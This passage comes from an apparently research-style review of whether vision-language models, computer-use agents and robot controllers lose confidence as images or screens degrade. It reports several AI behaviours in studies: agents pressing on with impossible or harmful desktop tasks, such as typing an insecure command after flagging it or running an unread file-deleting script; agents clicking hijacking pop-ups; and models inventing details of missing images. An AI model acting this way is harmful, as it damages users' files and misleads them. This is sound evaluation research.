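Ferdous also tried to correct the model's stated confidence with temperature scaling. On clean photographs the model was slightly underconfident, stating about 0.90 when it was right 99% of the time. The best-fitting temperature was therefore 0.5, which raised 0.90 to about 0.99 and cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction raised stated confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98 and the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76. The correction also worsened calibration in four milder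 conditions. No single temperature could have worked for both clean and dark images, because the model stated nearly the same confidence for both.

### Two accuracies for one model

One day later, Ferdous completed *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which tests the same Qwen2-VL-2B model with the same damage settings, again on 100 images from the same food collection. This time, the model's accuracy in severe low light is about 0.60, not 0.22.

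Both studies used the same worked example to ask for an answer line and a confidence line, so the prompt does not explain the difference, but they scored answers differently. The earlier study took the answer only from text after "Answer:", while the later one also accepted a bare reply such as "Beignets". In the later study, Ferdous warns that counting only explicit answer lines would understate the accuracy of models that ignore the format. If darkness made the model drop the format more often, the earlier study may have marked right answers as wrong.

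Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. More lenient scoring should raise accuracy in every condition, yet across the other 18 conditions the model's average accuracy was about 0.96 in the earlier study and 0.92 in the later one. In the later study, the model also gave a readable confidence number in 99% of its replies, which suggests few of them were bare labels. Something else probably changed between the runs, perhaps the wrong options paired with each photograph or the random noise.

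The first study's conclusion should therefore be weaker. If the true accuracy is 0.60, a stated confidence of 0.87 is 27 points too high, not 65. The model is still clearly overconfident, but it can still make out some of what the images show. The finding that internal confidence also fails in severe low light is less certain too. Any right answers that the scoring counted as errors probably had high internal confidence, and grouping them with real errors would have pulled the AUROC towards 0.5.

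Both studies use 100 images from a single collection and force the model to pick a dish. They can't show how the models would handle open questions, or whether the models would refuse to answer if allowed.

### Testing a threshold on worse images

*Bigger or Cheaper?* mainly compared three models that fit on the same inexpensive graphics card: a 2B model at full precision, the same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and a 7B model with the same compression. Compression saves memory, and it barely changed the 2B model's average accuracy, which went from 0.90 to 0.89. But it cut the average AUROC of the model's internal confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, and the share of replies with a readable confidence number from 99% to 64%.

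The compressed 7B model's internal confidence had the highest average AUROC, at 0.98. The model also gave a readable confidence number every time, but their AUROC averaged only 0.69 and never rose above 0.56 in low light.

Ferdous then tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on clean photographs would still work on damaged ones. For each compressed model, Ferdous set the threshold on internal confidence so that the model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then used the same threshold for the damaged ones.

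| Model | Condition | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers let through (of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4-bit | Clean | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Clean | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 0.48 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 0.65 | 0.82 | 12% |

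The 7B model comes close to graceful degradation. In severe low light it answered correctly on 80% of the photographs, but its confidence cleared the threshold on only 39%, and all of those answers were correct. An agent would therefore have unnecessarily handed about 41 in every 100 images to someone else. The 2B model also became less confident, but the drop was not concentrated on the images it got wrong, so some wrong answers still cleared the threshold.

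The sample is too small to prove that the 7B threshold is safe. A model with a true error rate of 7% would still get 39 answers in a row right about 6% of the time. Confidence scores from models of this size also aren't always useful. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model of the same size, had a constant internal confidence of about 0.999 on VQAv2, a general collection of questions about photographs, so no threshold could filter out its errors. The questions differ from Ferdous's, so both results can be right, but an operator would have to test the threshold again on each new model and task.

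### Fog measured in metres

A much larger test, reported in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, October 2026), used 1,000 photographs and five open-weight models with two to five billion parameters, although one model was tested on only 400 of the images and another on only 600. Fauzan and Surya drew a red box around one object in each photograph and asked which of four things it was. They started each reply with "Answer:" and took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so no reply could fail because of its format.

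They also replaced numbered severities with a physical scale. Visibility, V, is the distance at which fog cuts the contrast of a black object to 2%. An object at distance z keeps this share of its contrast:

share = exp(−3.912 × z / V)

At 13.8 metres, a typical distance in the photographs, the share is 42% when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. Software estimated the distances from single photographs, so the metre values are approximate.

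The table gives accuracy / average stated confidence for the four models that stated a usable number.

| Model | Clean | 62.5 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.38 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.92 | 0.24 / 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.29 / 1.00 |
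| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.61 |

Accuracy held up until visibility fell to around 60 metres, and it was down to about chance by 4 metres. Three of the models stated almost the same confidence throughout. Only Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence appreciably, and it still gave 0.61 when its accuracy was close to chance.

Fauzan and Surya measure the delay by comparing the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance with the visibility at which stated confidence has. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy had fallen halfway at 12.4 metres. Stated confidence had not fallen that far even at 1.95 metres, the thickest fog in the test, so it lagged by a factor of at least six. Thicker fog might not have lowered it enough either, because the model also stated 0.90 confidence when given a uniform grey image.

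Internal confidence was not much better in these four models, averaging between 0.68 and 0.84 in the thickest fog. It detected errors well in light fog, with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen3-VL-2B at 62.5 metres, but this fell to 0.53 at 1.95 metres. At visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in a simulated underwater version, the same model's answers with internal confidence of 0.9 or higher were right only 45% of the time. These results support Ferdous's warning that internal confidence can fail under severe damage, and they don't have the scoring problem. In the fifth model, SmolVLM2, internal confidence did fall with accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.38 as accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.25, though it started too low.

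Rewording the request for confidence changed the models' stated confidence but did not make it track accuracy. One version told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure, but in the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

The physical scale also shows that the standard graded-severity test stops too early. Fauzan and Surya matched the five fog levels of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the visibilities that leave the same contrast, which ranged from about 110 metres down to 55. Over that range, all five models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. In a benchmark that ends at severity 5, the models would appear robust to fog, because the test leaves out the denser fog in which confidence and accuracy diverge.

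### Giving the model a way to decline

The same models did much better when Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option: "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide." At 7.8 metres, the four models in the table chose it for 85% to 97% of questions, compared with 1% to 4% on clean images. So a model can state 90% confidence in an answer it would have declined to give if the prompt had offered that option.

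The option's wording affected how often models chose it. When it was "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for only 53% of questions in fog at 7.8 metres, and for no more than 30% at any level of the underwater test. The other three still chose it for 85% to 91% of questions in the same fog. SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option too often, selecting it for 96% of questions about clean images, although it could answer 85% of them correctly.

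The form of the question had a larger effect. Fauzan and Surya also asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a bus, and offered "yes", "no" and "I cannot tell". At 7.8 metres the four models chose "I cannot tell" for at most 10% of questions and mostly answered "no", with average internal confidence of 0.89 or more. An agent that asks such a model whether anyone is on the crossing could get a confident "no" because of the fog. InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence, however, fell from 0.94 to 0.40 in the yes-or-no task, though it rose slightly in the four-option task.

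Training can make models decline more reliably. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that before training, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered 71% of questions that its image could not support. After training, it answered 12% of them and wrongly declined only 4% of valid questions. The trained behaviour still depended somewhat on the prompt. When the instruction changed, one trained model went from answering 0.8% of questions about blank images to answering 6%. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train confidence directly, by giving the model clean and noisy versions of the same image and a reward based on its confidence.

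### Questions about images that are not there

The most extreme case is a missing image, which happens when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included number plates and medical diagnoses.

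Asadi and colleagues also found that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six well-known benchmarks without the images. In degraded-image tests, a model that can guess the answer from the question won't lose much accuracy as the picture gets worse, so its high confidence will look justified. Fauzan and Surya checked for this with their grey images, on which every model scored close to chance.

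OpenAI's results are more encouraging, but mixed. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more prone than earlier models to make up answers when images were missing. This was partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the rule instead of abstaining. Software agents often work under similar rules because another program has to read their output.

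The 9% for GPT-5 and the average of over 60% in *Mirage* are hard to compare because one test used chart questions, the other covered 20 subjects, from medicine to geography, and the models' settings may also have differed. The results still suggest that a low rate on one set of missing-image questions does not guarantee a low rate on another.

More recent models can often tell when an image is unrelated to the question if prompted to check. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 models with a structured prompt for this task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 were among the four that did at least as well as a purpose-built detector. Several weaker models still accepted between about a third and three quarters of the questions that the image didn't support. Phi-3.5-Vision accepted few, but only because it labelled nearly everything as unrelated, and its accuracy was about 47%.

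Models are worse at predicting how much a missing input matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested ten models, including two frontier commercial ones, on questions with either the image or some of the text missing. Restoring the missing part changed the answer for up to 70% of inputs in a typical case, but the models rarely predicted that it would. When they did report that they had too little information, they were often right.

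### The gap for current frontier models

No published study appears to have measured the stated confidence and accuracy of a frontier model released in 2026 at increasing levels of image degradation, such as fog, blur or darkness. Borszukovszki and colleagues tested commercial models from 2023 and 2024, and the studies by Ferdous and by Fauzan and Surya used small open-weight models.

Missing-image tests can't fill this gap, because they cover only the most extreme degradation and wouldn't show whether confidence fell later than accuracy did. At 15.6 metres, for instance, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 74% of the time but stated 93% confidence.

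The available trends don't support a confident guess either. In the fog test, Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence much more than Qwen3-VL-2B, which might mean larger models do better. But in the food test, the larger model improved mainly in its internal confidence, which users of commercial models often can't see. The missing-image results improved greatly from o3 to GPT-5, then partly reversed with GPT-5.2.

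The missing test would require few resources. Borszukovszki and colleagues needed only about 1,250 answers per model, which they collected through the companies' public interfaces. Their main constraint was checking open-ended answers by hand, and multiple-choice questions with an option to decline would mostly avoid this.

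## Do computer-use agents act more carefully when the screen is hard to read?

There is little evidence that computer-use agents act more carefully when the screen is hard to read. In tests with pop-ups, shrunken screenshots, delayed pages and lost connections, they complete fewer tasks and, where researchers have checked, take more unsafe actions. The two main benchmarks did not record how confident the agents were, so they can't show directly whether confidence fell along with accuracy. The main study of confidence in individual clicks used undamaged screenshots. Other studies have found that agents often continue with unclear or impossible tasks and rarely ask the user for help.

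### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to a model, along with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model works out which controls matter, locates the one it needs and writes an action, such as a click at x = 502, y = 310. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) calls the central problem "grounding", which means turning a task's aim into operations possible on the current screen. Some agents also receive a text description of the page and choose a control from a list instead of specifying a position on the screen.

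The agent that copies an invoice total into a payment form may mistake a "3" for an "8" in a low-resolution screenshot. A pop-up may cover the "Pay" button, or another window may hide the whole form. The page can also change after the software takes the screenshot. If a banner loads and pushes everything down, a click aimed at "Pay" will land on whatever was above it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, describes how a small position error leads to a misclick and a short delay leads to an action on an outdated screen. It is harder for the agent to judge how confident to be when the screen is outdated, because nothing in the image gives it a reason for doubt. The agent would have to account for the screenshot's age, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), or check the screen again just before clicking.

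### Nine disturbances on a desktop

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, took 369 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of tasks on a Linux desktop, and combined each one with nine disturbances, which makes 3,321 tasks. The best existing agent they tested was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight model trained to operate computers. Its success rates were:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 24.2% |
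| Red stars drawn over the screen | 23.3% |
| Subtitle drawn over the screen | 22.8% |
| Accidental click during the task | 22.5% |
| No network connection | 22.0% |
| Windows minimised during the task | 20.8% |
| Another application open on top | 19.3% |
| Screenshot at half size | 11.7% |
| Computer locked | 10.5% |
| Pop-up | 10.3% |

The published average is 18.7%, but that includes the undisturbed runs. Across the nine disturbances alone, the average is 18.1%.

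Pop-ups, locked computers and half-size screenshots caused most of the loss, but not all of it came from a poor view. The pop-up covers up to a quarter of the screen and has text instructing the agent to click at a given point to install an extension. In one run, the agent clicked the pop-up even though the button it needed was fully visible, so the pop-up misled the agent as well as obstructing it. With half-size screenshots, some clicks may also have missed because of an error in converting between sizes, since the test software shrinks the screenshot but not the screen.

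Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of some disturbances. The success rate fell gradually as they reduced the screenshot to 75%, 50% and 25% of its full width and height, and as they added more stars, accidental clicks or minimised windows. A gradual decline should give an agent time to become more cautious before it fails completely.

In the runs that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed no extra caution. With the network cut off, it kept trying to work online. On a locked computer, it kept acting although it did not know the password. When the test software minimised a window, the agent attributed the change to its own last action. After an accidental click opened a menu, it tried to save a file that it had not yet created. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents tend to assume their environment is working normally. That is plausible, but the examples come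 from one small model and don't show how often such errors occur.

An agent's instructions can also discourage caution. The agents could reply that they needed to wait or a task was impossible, but the prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o told them they had a good internet connection and should not give up easily. A model that followed this prompt would keep trying after a network error even if it had noticed the error. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a different prompt, so this doesn't explain its behaviour. The three commercial models completed only 4% to 8% of the undisturbed tasks, which makes the effect of a disturbance hard to measure. Newer models have since replaced them.

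Adding a second model to watch the screen helped. This "onlooker" checks for problems before the task starts and summarises what changed after each step. Together with extra training, it raised the success rate from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 10.5% to 20.2% on locked computers, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% with half-size screenshots. The onlooker's prompt named the two starting problems to look for, a locked computer and a missing network connection, and once the onlooker had reported one, the agent continued in a repaired environment. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would notice an unfamiliar fault by itself.

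### Noise on websites and phones

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with newer models. It has 172 web tasks, 35 phone tasks and 42 kinds of interface noise. Wu and colleagues compared seven agent frameworks, the software that shows a model the screen and carries out its actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried every task three times with noise and three times without, with up to 10 steps per attempt. In each condition, a task counted as a success if at least one of the three attempts worked.

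All seven agents did worse with noise. The relative fall in success ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. AppAgent completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks without noise and 3 with it, so its exact percentage depends on very few tasks. The success rate of the most successful agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%.

Wu and colleagues divide the noise into four categories:

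| Category | What the noise affects | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information appears, as with delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the content means, as with contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How the controls respond | 23.1% |
| Visual | What the agent sees, as with small text or banners | 16.0% |

Visual noise did the least harm, but many of the visual changes were mild, such as an unusual font. Blur Grayscale and Night Washout, two of the noise types that sound most like a poor view, caused almost no loss. That may only mean the text was still readable, much as the standard fog levels in the previous section barely affected accuracy.

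The agents also differed greatly in how they observed the screen. OpenManus lost only 6.2% of its success under visual noise, but it received text and no screenshots, so this result doesn't show that it can read a noisy screen. Claude Computer Use works only from screenshots, so its loss of just 6.6% is better evidence of that ability. Browser-Use lost 41.4% although it received both the page's structure and screenshots, possibly because noise can create a mismatch between the two. Wu and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because the frameworks differ in many ways at once.

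Temporal noise makes an agent's knowledge outdated. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent may correctly recognise everything on the screen and still act on an old assumption about what its last click did.

Noise also reduced safety, which Wu and colleagues define as the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence. Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the desktop and web agents. The two phone agents both fell from 100%, one to 80.0% and the other to 54.3%.

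The noise itself created new dangers, so the agents' scores could fall even if they didn't become more reckless when they couldn't see well. Some noise types are traps, such as a fake search bar, and a run can count as unsafe if the agent ends up on a page with the message "you are hijacked". An agent that was just as careful as before would score lower on pages with more of these traps. Still, the lower scores mean that any extra care the agents took did not offset the extra danger.

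### When a changed path means recovery

Success rates leave out how an agent reached its result. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure how far a noisy run departs from a clean run of the same task. They treat each step as a combination of the screen before the action, the action and the screen after it. Then they count the edits needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N

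S is the number of steps that the noisy run replaces, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of steps in the clean run. A rate of 0 means the two runs match. The rate can exceed 1 if the noisy run contains many extra steps.

In one example, the agent looks up a calorie count. In a simplified version of the clean run, it opens the search results and reports 100 calories. With noise, it types the query into a fake search pop-up, clicks the search icon when the Enter key doesn't work, lands on the "hijacked" page, goes back and reports that it found no result. If the simplified version's entries count as steps, the clean run has two, searching and reporting. The noisy run replaces both and adds two more, the second attempt at the pop-up and the return from the hijacked page, so the rate is (2 + 0 + 2) / 2 = 2.

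This agent was misled, but it also backed out of the wrong page and reported that it had no answer. A high rate can therefore reflect sensible recovery as well as confusion. Across all tasks, Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate, 1.34, and the highest success under noise, while AppAgent had the lowest rate, 0.79, and the lowest success. An agent that gives up early adds few steps, so its path can be closer to the clean one than that of an agent that works around the problem.

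Even when both the clean and the noisy run succeeded, the average rate was 0.81. Noise probably doesn't account for all of that difference, because an agent can take different routes on two clean runs of the same task. Comparing pairs of clean runs would give a baseline.

### What behaviour can reveal about confidence

Neither AgentHijack nor RealGUINoise recorded agents' stated or internal confidence, so their results can't be used to compare confidence with accuracy. The same behaviour can fit different levels of confidence. An agent that keeps clicking on a dead web page may be sure the page will load, or may doubt it but see no harm in another click. An agent that closes a pop-up and tries again has reacted to a change, but this doesn't show how likely it thought it was to succeed.

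The scores also don't show whether an agent was cautious. Both benchmarks measure success by the result, so an agent that stops because it can't read the screen scores the same as one that clicks the wrong button. An agent that takes extra steps to check the screen may also run out of steps before it finishes the task.

Safety scores help separate these cases, because an agent that stops in time fails the task but stays safe. AppAgent succeeded on 8.6% of the noisy tasks, and 45.7% of its noisy runs were unsafe, so cautious stopping can't explain all of its failures. A clearer test would record the agent's confidence before every action, let it ask or stop, and repeat each task at several levels of degradation.

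### A confidence score for each click

Researchers have developed several confidence scores for individual clicks. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence with each click. *SafeGround* (2026) samples several clicks for the same target and measures how much they differ. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces place-aware coordinate entropy, which requires less computation because it uses probabilities that the model has already computed.

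Many models write a click's position one digit at a time. For each digit, the model assigns a probability to every option from 0 to 9. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero if the model is certain of one digit, and about 2.30 if all ten are equally likely (using natural logarithms).

A wrong digit matters more in some places than in others. Changing 502 to 508 moves the click by six units, which may leave it on the same button, but changing 502 to 602 moves it by 100 units and probably onto something else. The method therefore gives the hundreds digit a weight of 100, the tens digit 10 and the units digit 1:

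weighted entropy = (100 × hundreds + 10 × tens + 1 × units) / 111

The score covers both the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and a lower weighted entropy means higher confidence. Li and colleagues illustrate it with two real clicks by EvoCUA-8B, an open-weight agent, in a statistics program. They give the entropies for the hundreds and units digits, and the tens values below are calculated from their averages.

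| Entropy | Right click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | 0.35 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the weighted average is (19 + 17.5 + 2.29) / 111 = 0.35. The plain average makes the correct click look less certain than the wrong one, because the model was unsure of the exact pixel. The weighted average makes the correct click look more certain. When Li and colleagues asked the model whether each click was correct, it gave a probability of 0.98 both times.

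They then compared the scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks in professional software where the agent must click the right item. The table shows how well each score detects errors, measured by AUROC, for three agents.

| Confidence score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates itself from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Model's probability that the click is right, when asked | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
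| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Plain digit entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Place-aware digit entropy | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The self-ratings were worse than chance for all three agents. Most of the improvement came from using the coordinate digits, and weighting them by place added only about 0.02 on average.

Li and colleagues also report data on two agents whose confidence fell much less than their accuracy on harder screens. On everyday interfaces, MAI-UI-8B clicked correctly 94.5% of the time, and the average probability of the tokens in its replies was 0.952. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its accuracy was 49.4%, but its average token probability was still 0.939. EvoCUA-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 35.2%, while its average token probability fell from 0.875 to 0.833. Averaging over the whole reply can hide uncertainty in the few digits that determine the click.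 The pattern is the same as in the fog tests, although these screens differed in difficulty rather than image damage.

The place-aware score could help an agent decide when to hand over. For EvoCUA-8B, withholding the least certain half of its clicks would have prevented 78.6% of the wrong ones, and 81.0% of the remaining clicks were right. These figures can't come from the same set of clicks as the 35.2% accuracy, because if only 35.2% of all clicks were right, at most 70.4% of any half could be. The handover test was probably easier than the full benchmark.

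Li and colleagues did not test degraded screenshots, and there are reasons to expect mixed results. If blur makes two distant buttons look alike, the model may split its probability between different hundreds digits, and the score would reflect that. If a pop-up leads the model to choose the wrong button, the model may still assign a probability near 1 to every digit it writes. An outdated screenshot would be worse, since the model could correctly locate the button in the image with high confidence after the real button has moved. The score also ranks clicks without giving a calibrated probability that each one is right. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the place weights can be used only if the model writes each digit as a separate token.

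### Pressing on with impossible or unclear tasks

Agents sometimes continue even when the problem is obvious. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They wrote 90 desktop tasks in three groups of 30. Tasks in the first group pair a harmless instruction with a harmful context, as when the agent has to post a text that turns out to be a threat. Tasks in the second group leave out necessary information, and those in the third contain contradictory or impossible requests.

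Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this tendency in 80.8% of runs on average. The rate was 74.0% for the unclear tasks and 87.4% for the contradictory or impossible ones. The models completed the undesired action less often, in 42.6% of runs for the first group and 28.9% for the second. The gap between showing the tendency and completing the action is larger for the second group partly because nearly half of its tasks were impossible to complete.

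In one unclear task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it. That script deleted all the files. The agents could have learned what they needed by reading the scripts first.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until the agents reliably showed this behaviour, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. Another model judged the runs, though its labels matched those of human reviewers in 93.75% of the cases they checked. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

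Asking the models to reflect before each step reduced the problem but did not remove it. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Some models expressed doubt but continued. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a command would make private files insecure, recommended a safer one, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk but still tried to create it because the user had asked for it.

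The screens in the test were clear, but these cases are still relevant to degraded screens because better perception or better calibrated confidence will not make an agent more careful if its uncertainty doesn't affect its actions.

### How often agents ask the user

The studies so far mostly tested agents that had nobody to ask. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) lets agents ask the user questions. Its agents use websites on behalf of someone wearing a camera, for example to order the product in the wearer's hand. The video may show only part of the package, or several objects that fit the request. In 28 of the tasks, the opening scene leaves the target ambiguous, and the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking the user. Asking uses up one of the agent's 20 steps.

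The agents mostly guessed on the 28 ambiguous tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded on 23, but it had not resolved the ambiguity in 20 of those, and it got an answer from the user in only one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 21, 18 of them without resolving the ambiguity, and it also got an answer from the user in only one. Both models completed all 28 tasks when given a full written description of the target instead of the video.

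Guessing is sometimes reasonable. The benchmark gives full credit for a lucky guess, and Terra's guesses were usually good, with a success rate of 23 in 28, or 82%. As a rough guide, Chow's rule implies that at this rate, acting without asking is better only if an error is less than about 5.6 times as bad as having to ask a question. That may be true of saving the wrong video, but probably not of sending a payment to the wrong person. The comparison assumes that an answer would always lead to success, so it slightly favours asking.

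The same benchmark tested whether agents correct themselves when a later view contradicts an earlier one. In 15 tasks, new video showed that the agent had been looking for the wrong item. Terra ended with the right choice in 13 of them, but Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did so in only one. Across 30 tasks with new video, alerting another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that the scene had changed raised its success rate from 43.3% to 50.0%, and describing the new scene raised it to 56.7%. The agent already had the images in every case, so some of its failures came from not recognising that they mattered.

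*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents also rarely asked for clarification when users' instructions left out constraints, such as which data an agent may open or which changes need approval. It estimated that asking did little to improve compliance, and recommends that users state these constraints before they delegate a task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent told to add a "note" to a slide added a comment instead. After this failed attempt, a simulated user explained that the note belonged in the speaker notes, and the agent then succeeded.

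None of these studies made the screen itself harder to read, so it is still unknown whether agents ask more often when it is. The question is especially important for people who can't check the screen themselves. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people's use of such agents, participants wanted an agent to confirm its assumptions and ask before any important click.

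## Do robot control models know when they cannot see well?

It is unclear whether robot control models become less confident when they cannot see well. No study found so far measures how their confidence changes as blur, darkness or noise increases. Some researchers have measured how often robots succeed with degraded images, and others have measured how well confidence predicts success, mostly with clean images. The closest test included noisy images, and the robot's confidence score before it moved predicted success no better than the average success rate did.

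### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and often readings from the robot's joints. It outputs one or more movements, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA, represents each movement as seven numbers, six for the motion of the arm and one for opening or closing the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks a bin much as a chatbot picks its next word, so each choice has a probability.

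Other VLAs, such as π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a smooth sequence of movements. This process doesn't directly give a probability for each movement.

Confidence is harder to measure in a vision-language-action model (VLA) than in a chatbot, whose confidence usually refers to an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. A VLA produces a long series of small movements, and several different movements may be equally good at any moment. Current VLAs also can't reliably answer when asked how sure they are.

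Confidence in the next movement also differs from confidence that the task will succeed. A robot that has just knocked over the wine bottle may be almost certain about moving its empty gripper towards the rack, although it can no longer complete the task. It may also be unsure whether to go left or right around a cup when either route would work.

### Movement confidence as a forecast of success

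Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether confidence in the next movement can predict success at the task. For OpenVLA, they measured confidence as the average probability of the seven chosen bins. If six bins have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.6, the confidence is 0.86. They computed it from the first image, before the arm moved, and compared it with whether the robot completed the task.

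They tested four VLAs on four sets of tasks in LIBERO, a popular simulator for robot arms, with 500 attempts per set. OpenVLA's results were:

| Task set | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 53.2% | 0.381 |

OpenVLA was worse calibrated on the tasks it found harder, as expected if its confidence hardly changes with difficulty. If all of its calibration error on the longer tasks was overconfidence, its average confidence there was about 91%. By contrast, UniVLA, another VLA, was mostly underconfident on the Spatial tasks. It succeeded on 97.2% of them but had an ECE of 0.162, and overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of that because confidence can't exceed 100%.

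A second measure, the Brier score, shows how little the first image reveals. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A constant confidence equal to the average success rate, p, scores p × (1 − p). For OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks, that would be 0.142, while the model's own confidence scored 0.150. The model's confidence did worse than the constant in all 22 combinations of model and task set, which included compressed versions of OpenVLA. Part of the shortfall comes from poor calibration, which engineers can correct, so the confidence may still contain some information about which attempts will fail.

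In tests with OpenVLA and UniVLA, calibration improved until roughly halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. For OpenVLA, the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest around that point. Zollo and Zemel's explanation for the late decline is that a model can remain sure of its next movement after the task has become impossible.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate with the wine bottle task how a robot could use this signal. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was close to an object. In one attempt, the robot knocked over the bottle. Its confidence had dropped early, and the rule would have stopped it before it touched the bottle. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have interrupted at least one successful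 attempt. The rule isn't ready for use because they worked out the stage of each task only after the task had ended and did not build a way to detect nearby objects.

### Rewording the instruction and rescaling the score

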